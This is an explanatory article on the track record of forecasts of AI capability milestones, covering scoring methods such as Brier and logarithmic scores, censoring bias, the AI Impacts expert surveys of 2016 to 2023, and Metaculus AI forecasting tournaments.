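# How accurately forecasters predict when AI systems reach capability milestones, with evidence from cybersecurity and agentic benchmarks

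## What a milestone forecast is and how it is scored

A milestone forecast is a prediction of when an artificial intelligence (AI) system will first reach a stated level of performance. The level is most often a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, but it can also be a feat such as winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These forecasts come from surveys of researchers, websites where anyone can enter a prediction, and statistical models that extend past trends. Many of the predicted dates have now passed, so the forecasts can be compared with what happened.

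Forecasters make such a comparison to find a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar past cases. The lecture notes *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021) use the example of whether the US president in November 2021 would still be in office three years later. Presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, or about 84%. Counting only terms that had lasted at least 288 days, as his had, gives 49 of 53, or 92%.

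Forecasts have base rates too. A reader told that an AI system will pass a certain test by next summer usually cannot check the reasoning, but can ask how often similar past forecasts were too early or too late, and by how many months. The presidential example also shows the method's weakness, since the answer moved by eight percentage points when the group of similar cases changed. A one-year forecast of a coding score and a thirty-year forecast about a whole profession may not belong in the same group.

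### Five benchmarks, and what counts as a score

Forecasters have repeatedly used the same few tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes five of them. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems, mostly bugs, from public software projects written in Python. OSWorld has 361 everyday computer-use tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning research problems, scored so that 0 matches the starting code, 1 matches human experts, and a system that outperforms the experts scores above 1. FrontierMath has several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Cybench takes its tasks from professional-level security competitions, in which contestants look for weaknesses in computer programs. All except FrontierMath are agentic benchmarks, meaning the AI system has to carry out multi-step tasks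 with tools such as a computer terminal.

A score on any of these tests depends not only on the model but also on the benchmark version, the prompts and software around the model, the computing budget and the marking procedure (Costa, 2026, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*). The tools, prompts, attempts and computing time that testers give a model to bring out its best performance are usually called elicitation. Scores for the same model can differ widely. OpenAI reported a score of about 25% for its model o3 on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI's own highest figure for o3 was 18.7%. o3 would have met a forecast of "20% on FrontierMath" by OpenAI's figure but not by Epoch AI's.

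So a usable forecasting question names in advance the source that will settle it. A question's resolution is the official decision on its answer. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts from the public, compares the resolution criteria to a legal contract. It leaves a question unscored if the facts remain too unclear to decide the answer.

### Date questions and score questions

Forecasters may be asked to predict when an AI system will reach a given level (a date question) or what the best score will be on a given date (a score question). Errors are measured in units of time for date questions and in units of the score for score questions.

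For a date question, the timing error is the gap, in months or years, between the predicted date and the date a system first reached the level. The forecast was too late if the milestone came before the predicted date, and too early if it came after.

With a score question the error comes in points, and a reader who wants a timing error has to convert it. Suppose the best score on an invented benchmark is 40% at the start of January, and a forecaster expects 68% at the end of December. The score in fact climbs 4 points a month and finishes the year at 88%, which is 20 points above the forecast. It passed 68% at the end of July, so the forecast level arrived about five months early. As a formula:

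timing error in months ≈ (final score − forecast score) ÷ points gained per month

The error in months depends as much on the monthly gain as on the size of the miss. At 10 points a month, the same 20-point error would equal only two months. Near the maximum score, where progress often slows sharply, a 3-point error could equal half a year. Saturation is the point at which scores are so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates one system from another. Scores also rise in jumps as companies release new models, so the recorded crossing date, where one exists, is a better measure than the error divided by the monthly gain. If the final score falls short of the forecast, there is no crossing date yet, and the formula gives only a guess at the remaining wait.

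### Medians, intervals and coverage

An aggregate forecast combines many people's predictions into one, usually by taking the median, which is the middle value when the predictions are sorted. A single forecaster can also have a median date, which is the date by which they think the milestone has a 50% chance of being reached.

Neither kind of median shows uncertainty, so many surveys also ask for an 80% interval, a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true value. Coverage is the share of intervals that did contain it. Over many questions, coverage should be about 80%. A much lower figure means that forecasters were overconfident and made their ranges too narrow.

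The website AI Digest surveyed forecasts for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI found that 76.5% of 132 intervals for FrontierMath contained the final score. That is close to the target, but it is weaker evidence than 132 separate tests would be, because all the intervals are for the same outcome and one surprising model release could make most of them wrong at once. Coverage also doesn't measure how wide the intervals are, so a forecaster who always answers "between 0% and 100%" would have perfect coverage.

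### Scoring a probability

Many questions have a yes-or-no form, for example whether any system will pass 70% before July, and the forecaster answers with a probability. The Brier score measures the squared error of that answer:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, the best, to 1, the worst. A forecaster who gave 10% to an event that then happened scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average score is above 0.25 would have done better by giving 50% every time.

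The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

The logarithmic score for the same 10% forecast is −ln(0.1), or about 2.30, and for a 50% forecast it is about 0.69. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for extreme forecasts. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.980 and the logarithmic score is 4.6. After a forecast of 0.1%, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, while the logarithmic score rises to 6.9.

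Published scores are not always directly comparable because scoring conventions vary. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) uses the versions above, in which lower is better. Metaculus omits the minus sign in the logarithmic score, so 2.30 becomes −2.30 and higher is better. *Scoring Rules* (Zhang and Ding) adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and reverses the sign, so a Brier score of 0.81 becomes −1.62.

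Why not simply award people the probability they gave to the right answer? Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows the trouble with a fair die. The true chance of a six is about 17%. Under the simple rule, a forecaster who honestly answers 17% earns 0.72 on average, but one who answers 5% earns 0.80, so the rule pays people to exaggerate. A proper scoring rule removes the temptation. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough to prove it. If a forecaster believes that the chance is q and answers p, the expected score is

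q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and this is smallest when p equals q. The logarithmic score has the same property.

Questions about dates and scores often require a probability distribution over the possible answers. The logarithmic score is calculated from the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value. The continuous ranked probability score is also common, and it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

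### No change and trend extrapolation

A score or error means little without a baseline to compare it with. Two very simple forecasts serve as baselines, and a forecaster who cannot beat them adds no predictive value.

The first is no change, the assumption that the future will look like the present. It is harder to beat than it sounds. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple forecasting methods, cites a study of several businesses in which half of the forecasts did no better than it. In AI it is usually a weak baseline because scores keep rising, and it gives no date for when a milestone will be reached.

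Trend extrapolation, which continues the past rate of improvement, is a harder baseline to beat. Suppose the invented benchmark had been rising by 3 points a month before the forecast. The no-change forecast for December would be 40%, and the trend forecast would be 76%. If the true result was 88%, the forecaster's 68% missed by 20 points, which is better than the no-change forecast's 48 but worse than the trend forecast's 12.

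This straight line would pass 100%, the maximum possible score, after 20 months. The lecture notes *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* suggest using an S-shaped curve when there is an obvious limit, such as 100% here, but add that in many other cases growth slows without flattening. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead estimates an overall capability score for each model and extrapolates that score at 0.55 units a year, so the forecast does not depend on a single test that may saturate within months.

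Even then, extrapolation has two further problems. It assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. The benchmark can also change. Costa compared six models tested on both MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In a straight-line fit, a 10-point gap on MMLU corresponded to a gap of about 13 points on MMLU-Pro. A trend line through scores from both exams would mix the models' progress with the effect of changing exams.

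### Why pooling helps

In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of the weight of an ox at a competition, and the middle guess was within nine pounds of the actual weight. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review more than fifty years of later research and conclude that combined forecasts are, on average, substantially more accurate than the individual forecasts they combine.

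The mean of several forecasts never misses by more than the forecasters do on average, as the review *Forecasting* (2020) explains, and it misses by less whenever the forecasts fall on both sides of the truth. Suppose the true score is 72. Forecasts of 60 and 80 miss by 12 and 8 points, or 10 on average, but their mean is 70, which misses by only 2 because the errors mostly cancel. Forecasts of 60 and 66 are both too low, so their mean of 63 misses by 9, which is also their average error. The median lacks this guarantee, but a few extreme forecasts hardly affect it. Wang and colleagues report little agreement among researchers on whether the mean or the median is more accurate.

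Pooling forecasts does not remove an error that all the forecasters share. People who read the same news and extrapolate from the same trend will tend to miss in the same direction, so the median of even a thousand such forecasts will tend to miss that way too. This is a real possibility in AI, where forecasters watch a small number of companies and benchmarks.

### Censoring

The timing error of a date forecast can't be calculated until a system reaches the milestone. The milestones that can be scored at any given time therefore include too many that were reached early. Statisticians call the problem of missing dates censoring.

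Suppose ten milestones are all predicted to arrive in four years, and they actually arrive after 1, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6 and 7 years. The forecasts are unbiased, because the average arrival is exactly four years, with five milestones early and five late. But someone who checks at the end of year three will see only the four milestones reached by then, all of them early, by nearly two years on average. They might naturally but wrongly conclude that the forecasters badly underestimated the pace of progress.

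Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, demonstrated the effect with a simulated forecaster who knew the true probability of each of 100,000 events. When scored before all the deadlines had passed, the forecaster's probabilities seemed too low. Lehmann then looked at 2,018 resolved events on Metaculus. Only 35 had resolved before a deadline that was still in the future, but including them raised the apparent frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by about 1.5 percentage points.

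One remedy is to wait and count only the forecasts whose deadlines have passed. Score questions meet this condition by design, since each has an answer on its date. The other remedy is to compare the number of milestones forecasters expected by today with the number that arrived. This works sooner but requires forecasts with probabilities. In the invented case, forecasters who gave each of the ten milestones a 40% chance of arriving within three years expected four to arrive, and four did.

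Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, applied this second check to 41 date questions about AI. Forecasters had given 11 of the 41 milestones at least a 25% chance of arriving by the time of the check. Their probabilities imply that about six or more of those 11 should have arrived, but only four had. This is weak evidence that the forecasts were too early, because the sample is small and the resolution of one question was open to dispute. Six of the seven questions that had resolved did so earlier than predicted, which on its own suggests that milestones were arriving sooner than forecast, but the full set does not support that conclusion.

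## The 2016 survey of AI researchers and its 32 dated milestones

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). They contacted 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading conferences, and 352 (21%) answered. The tasks ranged from beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds to proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. Each respondent saw four tasks chosen at random, so some forecasts rest on answers from only two or three dozen people.

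Respondents estimated when each task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. This wording later caused problems because nobody can directly observe what a laboratory could have built.

### Two ways of asking the same question

Half of the respondents gave the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half gave the probability that each task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing). Someone with a settled opinion should give matching answers under both framings. For example, someone who answers "ten years" for a 50% chance that AI can produce a hit song should also answer "50%" for the probability within ten years.

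The two groups' answers often didn't match. The median respondent in the first group gave ten years for an even chance of an AI-written song good enough to reach the US Top 40, but the second group's median probability within ten years was only 27.5%. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), an account by the research group behind the survey, the first group gave 50 years for an even chance of automating the work of AI researchers, while the second group gave a 10% chance within 50 years. The two groups agreed on an even chance of automating truck drivers' work in ten years.

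Changing the description of the event had an even larger effect. Respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers in 45 years, but they expected the automation of every occupation, which is nearly the same event, to take 122 years.

Grace and colleagues had no evidence that either framing was more accurate, so they pooled the answers from both. They fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and used the year in which the average reached 50% as the forecast. The forecasts for 20 of the 32 milestones fell within ten years, by mid-2026.

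### Ten milestones met, about nine expected

In March 2023, AI Impacts published a scoring of the 32 forecasts by Levermore (2023) of the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He used only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the shortest period in the other framing would not end for another three years. He judged that AI systems had publicly met 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. The respondents' probabilities implied that about nine would be met by then.

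The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Levermore then tested whether a different pace would have scored better. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 worsened the score to about 0.26, and dividing every wait by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29, so the respondents seem to have had the overall pace about right.

They were worse at predicting which milestones would come first. A forecaster who knew only that about nine of the 32 would arrive, and so gave each milestone a 29% chance, would also have scored about 0.21. Levermore found some evidence that respondents could distinguish between milestones, since the score worsened to 0.31 when he randomly swapped the forecasts among them. But he did this only once, and the average over all possible swaps is about 0.27. His method also made the respondents look somewhat less accurate, because it rounded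 most forecasts down to the nearest of the three stated probabilities. For example, a milestone with a 10% chance at year three and a 50% chance at year ten counted as 10% throughout. He estimated that his shortcuts raised the score by 5 to 10%.

The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same survey separately in 2023 and assigned a year to each milestone that had been reached. The table compares his dates with the forecasts for six milestones. All times are in years from mid-2016.

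| Milestone | Wait for an even chance, fixed-probabilities framing | Wait for an even chance, both framings pooled | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 3.6 | 2019 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert with web access | 5 | 7.2 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 7 | 9.6 | 2023 |
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | 10 | 8.2 | 2021 |
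| Fold laundry as well as a clothing-store employee | 5.5 | 5.6 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best human players at Angry Birds | 4 | 3 | Not by 2023 |

The clearest success was the forecast for poker, which was for 2019. That year, a program called Pluribus beat professional players, including a World Series of Poker champion, at Texas hold 'em.

The accuracy of the essay forecast depends on which of the survey's figures the scorer chooses afterwards. Respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing gave seven years, which points to 2023, and Alexander singles out that forecast as exactly right. The pooled forecast in the original paper was 9.6 years, or early 2026, and by that figure the milestone came more than two years early. The graders also disagreed about the outcome, since Levermore did not count the essay milestone as met in February 2023.

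The Angry Birds forecast, by contrast, was too early. The median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of beating the best players by 2020 and a 90% chance by 2022, but no system had done so by early 2023. This may be weak evidence about AI's abilities, because the survey asked what a laboratory could do if it tried, and few seem to have made a serious attempt.

### Objections to the verdicts

Levermore counted a milestone only if a system had publicly met it. He accepted that this probably makes the count too low, because a milestone can be feasible even if no one has reached it. He compensated in part by comparing the milestones met in 6.5 years with those respondents expected to be feasible after 5.5, which gave laboratories a year to do the work but doesn't correct for tasks that no laboratory cared about.

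Other objections concerned single milestones. The sorting task called for a system that learns to sort long lists without being given the form of the solution, but the evidence for it was a fast sorting algorithm rather than a language model. The Python task gave the system only a specification and some examples, but code-writing models had probably seen the answer in their training data. The reply was that "given" refers to what the system receives when it is used, not to its training. Critics also doubted that machines could transcribe accented speech in a noisy room as well as a typical person. By contrast, some readers thought that ChatGPT already translated as well as an untrained bilingual person and that newer chatbots could write the essay. StarCraft 2 was also a close case, because DeepMind's AlphaStar had outranked 99.8% of human players but had not shown that it could beat the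 very best players half of the time.

The published verdicts make it possible to rerun the calculation under each reading:

| Reading | Milestones met | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: sorting, Python and transcription not met | 7 | 0.16 |
| As published | 10 | 0.21 |
| Generous: essay, translation and StarCraft 2 also met | 13 | 0.26 |

Under the strict reading, the respondents were slightly too optimistic about the pace of AI, because they expected about nine milestones to arrive and seven did. Under the generous reading, they were too pessimistic. The Brier score is best under the strict reading, but mostly because of the rounding. With most forecasts set to 10%, each arrival among them adds 0.81 to the total and each non-arrival adds only 0.01, so fewer arrivals nearly always mean a better score. Comparing the counts is more informative, but it can't settle whether the respondents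 expected progress to be too fast or too slow.

### The effect of censoring

Six of the ten milestones that Levermore counted as met arrived at least three years earlier than their median forecast of ten years. Censoring accounts for much of this apparently serious underestimate of AI, because the ten exclude milestones that had not yet been met.

The eight milestones with a median predicted date within the 5.5-year window give a fairer test. AI systems had met four of them: poker, sorting, simple factual questions and grouping unfamiliar images. They had not met the other four, which were Angry Birds, StarCraft 2, laundry and learning Atari games in 20 minutes. The respondents' probabilities implied that about five of these eight would be met, along with about four of the 24 milestones with later median dates. Four of the eight and six of the 24 were actually met, but with numbers this small,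 chance could easily account for both differences.

Alexander reports that six milestones were early and six late, but the dates in his table give six early and eight late. No system had yet reached five of those eight. Neither count leans strongly in one direction, but the misses do differ by field. Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than the respondents expected in text and coding, and more slowly in robotics and game playing.

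### The 2022 survey and the milestones already met

A follow-up survey in 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), recontacted the 2016 respondents and matched 49 individual answers across the three years. It changed the wording of many questions, including the definition of human-level AI, so most of its dates can't be compared with the earlier ones. AI Impacts kept the original wording when it repeated its survey between June and August 2022. It contacted about 4,271 researchers and received 738 responses.

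Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone slipped by three years, by Alexander's calculation. If respondents had had a particular year in mind for each milestone and had learned nothing new, the dates should have stayed about the same. He suggests that many respondents instead chose a number of years that sounded right for a hard but possible problem, such as six or ten, and that the same number still sounded right in 2022. This habit alone would have moved the dates by six years, about twice the actual slippage.

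Alexander's more damaging complaint is that respondents to the 2022 survey gave future dates for milestones that AI had already reached. The survey kept all the old tasks, and respondents put the poker milestone in 2027, eight years after Pluribus. They put image grouping and simple Python code in 2025, although Alexander dates both to 2021.

Respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something already done, and so read the task as harder than it was. Alexander answers with five milestones that he and his fellow judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed. Those milestones had not been met when respondents answered, so this assumption could not have misled them, yet they still expected waits of four to ten years. This is a good reply, although the five are not independent tests because they were all credited to the same product.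 A stricter reading of the tasks could also explain part of the gap. A researcher who thought a model trained on existing code had not really met the Python milestone could reasonably give it a later date.

Overall, Alexander found that nine milestones had come earlier than the 2022 respondents predicted and none later. No milestone could have been late by 2023, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024. But that does not explain why respondents had thought the early arrivals so unlikely. For eight of the nine, they had given less than a 10% chance of arrival by the date on which it happened. Even if they had given all 32 milestones a 10% chance of arriving that soon, only about three would have been expected to do so.

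Respondents also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and actual order. The 2016 survey's apparent accuracy may therefore be partly luck. Guesses of five to ten years happened to fit tasks that language models were about to solve, but the same guesses no longer fit when made six years later.

### The 2023 survey

OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the second and third surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, from October 2023. That survey was much larger than the second, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues and about 250 estimates for each task. Predicted dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11. On average they moved one year earlier in the fourteen months between the surveys, so the expected wait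 shrank by about two years. AI Impacts reported that the wait for an AI-written novel that could make the New York Times best-seller list fell by more than half, with the predicted date moving to about 2030.

The long-range forecast moved much further. In 2016, respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The framing effect persisted, with the even chance 17 years away for respondents who named years and 34 years away for those who named probabilities. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift that followed ChatGPT's release.

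Despite seven years of fast progress, researchers still expected most of these milestones to come later than the 2016 respondents had. In the journal version of the paper, published in 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared 18 tasks with the original survey and found that the predicted date had moved later for 15 and earlier for three.

The 2023 survey had 39 tasks, seven of them new. Alexander's grading counted 11 of the repeated tasks as already met in 2023. Those 11 can't be used to measure foresight, because the right answer was zero years or close to it. The new tasks are a better test. They include building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model without human help. Respondents gave each at least an even chance of being achieved by 2028, and neither forecast had come due by late 2026.

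## Metaculus forecasts of AI progress, 2019 to 2023

The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys answered once, and nobody scored their answers at the time. Metaculus users can keep revising a forecast until the question closes. The site scores every forecast, and some of its tournaments pay prizes. If practice, feedback and money make forecasts of AI progress more accurate, the improvement should be visible in the site's record.

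### How the site combines predictions

The site's main aggregate is the Community Prediction, a median that favours recent forecasts. Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each person and numbers them from the oldest (1) to the newest. Forecast number n then gets a weight proportional to

e^√n

With 100 forecasters, the 12 most recent forecasts hold about half the total weight. The aggregate can therefore shift after news before most people have updated. On numerical questions, each person submits a probability curve over the possible answers, and the site combines the curves using the same weights. It hides the aggregate when a question first opens so that the earliest forecasts don't anchor later ones.

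Until November 2024, the site also maintained a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with better track records and then "extremised" the result (pushed it further from 50%). Across all questions that resolved in 2021, the two aggregates had almost the same Brier score (0.107 and 0.108), but they differed more on AI questions.

### The Open Philanthropy tournament

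In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money. Their horizons ranged from six months to more than six years, and 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the Metaculus Prediction for each of these 69 at the time the question closed. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, research paper counts in various fields, and economic indicators such as technology companies' share prices.

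Prieto checked for bias by measuring how much of each forecast's probability lay below the true value, reversing the scale for measures where a lower number is better. For example, forecasters predicted the best score in January 2022 on COCO, a test of finding objects in pictures. Their median forecast was 58.9, and the result was 63.3. They had put 93% of their probability below that result, so progress was faster than they thought likely.

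If forecasts are well calibrated, these percentages should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with an average near 50%. About a tenth of the results should fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast, a tenth in the next, and so on. If forecasters underestimate progress, too many results will fall near the top.

A statistical test on all 69 questions together found no departure from an even spread. But that was because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Averaging Prieto's percentages by type of question gives:

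| Type of question | Resolved | Average share of probability below the result | Results in the top quarter of the forecast | Results in the bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 63% | 15 | 7 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37% | 0 | 3 |
| Computing power | 10 | 24% | 0 | 4 |
| Number of papers | 17 | 23% | 0 | 9 |

Forecasters underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of papers. They also overestimated on economic questions, though that could be chance. Prieto found that errors on the benchmark questions differed significantly from those on the computing power and paper questions, and less clearly from those on the economic questions.

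The statistical tests treat the 32 benchmark questions as independent, but the questions overlap. They cover only 13 measures, most of which were asked about on two or three dates. Two of the 13 are performance indexes for image classification and object detection, tasks that other questions also covered. A single strong computer-vision paper could therefore push several results above the forecast, so the bias is less certain than the tests suggest. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress.

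### How far off the benchmark forecasts were

Most of the benchmark errors were small in points. For COCO in June 2021, the median forecast was 57.4 and the result was 58.7. But forecasters were so sure the record would not change that they put 97% of their probability below the result. The question closed in mid-February, and a paper beat the record about a month later. Performance therefore reached the expected level about three months before the target date, a large timing error for a forecast made only four months ahead.

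The later COCO questions give looser limits on the timing error. The median forecast for January 2022 was slightly above the record from the previous June, so the error was at most seven months. The median for February 2023 was 63.5, and the record had reached 63.3 thirteen months earlier.

Progress on other benchmarks was slower than forecast. Forecasters expected the best score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, to reach 91.9% by February 2023, but it stayed at its June 2021 level of 90.9%. The best score on WikiSQL, which tests turning questions into database queries, also did not change, and the forecast for 2023 was almost four points too high.

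Only 10 of the 32 benchmark results fell within the middle 50% of the forecast distribution, compared with the 16 expected from well-calibrated forecasts. The forecasts were overconfident as well as too low on average, so correcting only for the bias would still have left too many results outside that range.

Prieto's notes on individual questions suggest that the forecasts were low partly because forecasters moved towards the current score when months passed without a new record, leaving too little room for a jump. For example, the forecast for an index of image-classification performance started close to the eventual result and then drifted down. Several of the jumps that followed were not unusual when viewed over a few years. In effect, forecasters had switched from extrapolating the trend to forecasting no change, and the trend would have been more accurate on these questions.

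Much of the error on the other questions had little to do with AI. Forecasts of how much computing power a dollar would buy in a graphics chip in January 2022 were three times the actual figure, because pandemic shortages and cryptocurrency mining had driven up prices. A fall in the stock market caused errors in the share price forecasts. Forecasters also expected the number of papers to keep growing exponentially. They predicted about 9,600 new papers on natural language processing in the year to January 2022, but there were about 8,100.

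Prieto raises the possibility that AI advances quickly on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind, but gives reasons to doubt it. The supercomputers in the questions mostly run scientific simulations rather than train AI, and paper counts over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the forecasts also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

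### Accuracy against a uniform guess

The mean logarithmic score in the tournament was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on the site (questions answered with a number or date rather than yes or no). Higher scores are better, and a uniform guess, which spreads probability evenly over the allowed range, scores zero. The logarithm is base 2, so a score of 0.701 means that forecasters typically put about 1.6 times as much probability near the true value as a uniform guess did. The site-wide score corresponds to 4.5 times as much.

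About 70% of the tournament's forecasts beat the uniform guess. Peter Mühlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus, objected that this sounds worse than it is. Even someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice beats a uniform guess over the eleven totals only two-thirds of the time. He also thought the comparison with 2.17 was unfair, because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus.

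Forecasts beat the uniform guess less often on benchmark questions (19 of 32, or 59%) than on the others (29 of 37, or 78%). The average benchmark score was 0.79, but nearly all of it came from four questions on which forecasters had concentrated their probability very close to the result. The other 28 averaged 0.04, almost the same as a uniform guess would score. This may be partly because the uniform guess is hard to beat when a question allows only a narrow range of answers.

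An earlier Metaculus series, from late 2019 and early 2020, had a smaller crowd of top forecasters and AI safety experts. Their mean score on 11 continuous questions was 1.766, much better than the tournament's 0.701, and their forecasts showed no sign of bias. However, the questions were different, and there were very few of them.

### Horizon and crowd size

Prieto found no drop in accuracy between horizons of under a year and horizons of about two years, although forecasts are usually expected to get worse as they reach further ahead. The estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval running from a loss of 0.002 points per day to a gain of the same size, or about 0.7 points over a year. A loss that large would eliminate the tournament's average advantage over a uniform guess, so the result does not rule out a serious decline.

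The number of forecasters made no measurable difference either. Every question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and Prieto points to other evidence that most of the gain from adding people comes before there are 30. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether 25 forecasters are better than five, the range where adding people would be expected to help most.

### The dispute over "near chance"

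A few months before Prieto's analysis, Grilo (2023) reported in *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* that the Community Prediction's Brier score was 0.126 across all yes-or-no questions but 0.237 in the site's "artificial intelligence" category. A forecaster who always answers 50% would score 0.25, so Grilo described the AI forecasts as close to random.

Metaculus (2023), in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, replied that this category held only some of its AI questions. Its staff combined four overlapping categories and found 152 resolved questions, 64 yes-or-no and 88 continuous. They scored the continuous questions with the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier score over every possible threshold. Lower scores are better on both measures.

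| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | Continuous ranked probability score, 88 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus argued that the community's score of 0.207 is further from chance (0.25) than it looks, because even a perfect forecaster can't score zero on uncertain events. Someone who correctly gives an event a 30% chance has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is worse than 0.207. In a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

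This is a good defence of the forecasters' calibration, but it doesn't make the forecasts more useful. A forecaster who answers 45% to every question may be perfectly calibrated and still tell the reader very little. Grilo's comparison still holds for usefulness, since the AI forecasts were less informative than Metaculus forecasts in general. Metaculus suspects this is because AI questions are harder.

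Always answering 50% is also a rather artificial baseline. A follow-up, *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023), tested a forecaster who knew only how often earlier questions in the same category had resolved "yes". This forecaster used Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of "yes" results and two to the number of questions, so that 3 out of 10 becomes 4 out of 12, or 33%. In the AI categories it scored 0.248, practically no better than always answering 50%, which suggests that the crowd's forecasts contained information beyond the base rate.

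It is less clear how accurate Metaculus forecasts were well in advance. Grilo replied to readers of the first post with scores for AI forecasts made a year before the questions resolved. The Community Prediction scored 0.254, slightly worse than a coin flip, and the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107. Milestone forecasts are most useful that far ahead, but only 13 questions had been open that long, so neither figure is reliable.

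The ranking of the two aggregates reversed on continuous questions, where the plain Community Prediction did slightly better. Mühlbacher attributes this to extremising, which worsened the overconfidence the community already showed on its worst continuous AI questions. Giving more weight to skilled forecasters and extremising the result seem to have helped only on yes-or-no questions.

The result for continuous questions, about 44% better than the baseline, seems hard to reconcile with Prieto's narrow win over a uniform guess on an overlapping set of questions. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. The continuous ranked probability score gives credit for near misses, so a forecast that is off by one point on a benchmark does well. The logarithmic score gives no such credit, so a narrow forecast centered one point away scores poorly. The COCO forecast for June 2021 scored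 −2.61 for this reason. Metaculus also averaged its scores over the whole time each question was open, while Prieto used the forecast at closing.

### The opposite bias, and questions nobody resolved

Charles Dillon's 2021 examination found weak evidence, from 41 questions about when milestones would occur, that forecasters expected them too early. It also covered 41 questions about whether a development would happen by a given date. Forecasters' probabilities implied that 17 or 18 of these developments would happen, and 11 did. If the events were independent, a shortfall that large had only about a 2.5% chance of arising by luck. They were probably not independent, since a slow year for AI would affect many at once, and most of the questions ran for less than three months. Dillon concluded that the evidence for over-optimism was weak.

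He also looked at 16 numerical questions. Eight resolved toward faster or riskier AI progress than forecast and eight the other way, but only two of the results fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution.

Dillon's and Prieto's findings don't necessarily contradict each other. A benchmark record needs only one team among many to publish a better result, while a specific development by a specific date may need a particular group to attempt it and document it in the required way. Dillon found questions that resolved against AI because nobody seemed to have tried, and one where a system had met the technical conditions but its makers had not submitted the result to a journal, which the question required.

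Some questions were also overdue: their dates had passed, but nobody had recorded an answer. After Dillon published, the person who wrote many of them promised to resolve up to 40 within weeks, but had not done so eighteen months later. Dillon's full set had 259 questions, so as many as 15% may have been missing for this reason alone.

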